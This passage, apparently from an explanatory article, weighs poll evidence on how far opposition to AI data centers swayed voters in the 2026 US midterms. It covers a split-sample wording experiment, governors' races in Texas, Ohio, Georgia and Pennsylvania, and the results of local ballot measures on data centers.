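| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were crucial | about 25% |
| TrueDot, whole sample | Data centers were their most important issue | 3% |
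| Cygnal | AI drove their vote | 1% |

Question wording explains part of the spread. TrueDot randomly split its sample into halves of about 976 people each. It asked one half how much the candidates' positions had influenced them, and asked the other half to start by saying whether they had been influenced at all. The 24-point difference between the halves has a margin of error of roughly 5 points, so with random assignment it must come from the wording. Many people say an issue had some influence on them when a pollster asks how much it mattered. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number, but that doesn't undermine the comparison between the halves.

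The NBC figure is also lower than those for other issues in the same poll. Around 90% of voters called government corruption and the cost of living crucial or major factors, while 74% said the same of the war in Iran and 73% of immigration enforcement.

Even an issue that few people rank first can decide a close race. If data centers were the top issue for 3% of Ohio's voters, as in TrueDot's national sample, and all of them had switched from Husted to Brown, the margin would have moved by 6 points, slightly more than Brown's lead. But many would have voted for a Democrat anyway. If only a third had switched, the margin would have moved by 2 points.

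This calculation may still understate the effect. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that voters worry about data centers mainly because of electricity prices, so some who named the cost of living as their top issue may have had data centers in mind. But the article also says it would be silly to credit the Democrats' large margins to any single issue, since Trump and his party were unpopular on almost everything.

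It also mentions an analysis of advertising that found Democrats who emphasized data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't. Campaigns may have used the message most in the hardest races, so this doesn't show that it failed. A better test would compare the shift toward Democrats since the last election in similar districts with and without a fight over data centers.

The governors' races offer mixed evidence on whether opposing data centers helped candidates. Democrats who took a hard line on data centers ended long Republican control of the governorship in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had also called for restrictions late in the campaign, and he lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to halt new approvals. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania,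 a Democrat who had declared the state "all in on AI" in 2025 and later asked for guardrails, won another term.

Exit polls by party suggest why opposition to data centers may have moved fewer votes than its size implies. In the CBS poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed one in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans were also opposed and still voted predominantly for their own party, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The 25-point gap between the parties is similar to the 24-point gap in an August survey by University of Massachusetts researchers, who argue in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that Republican ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt the party.

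Those Republicans could express the same opinion elsewhere on the ballot without voting for a Democrat. Lundry counted 47 local measures on data centers in ten states, and the side favoring restrictions won 46 of them, with a median vote share of about 77%. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions.
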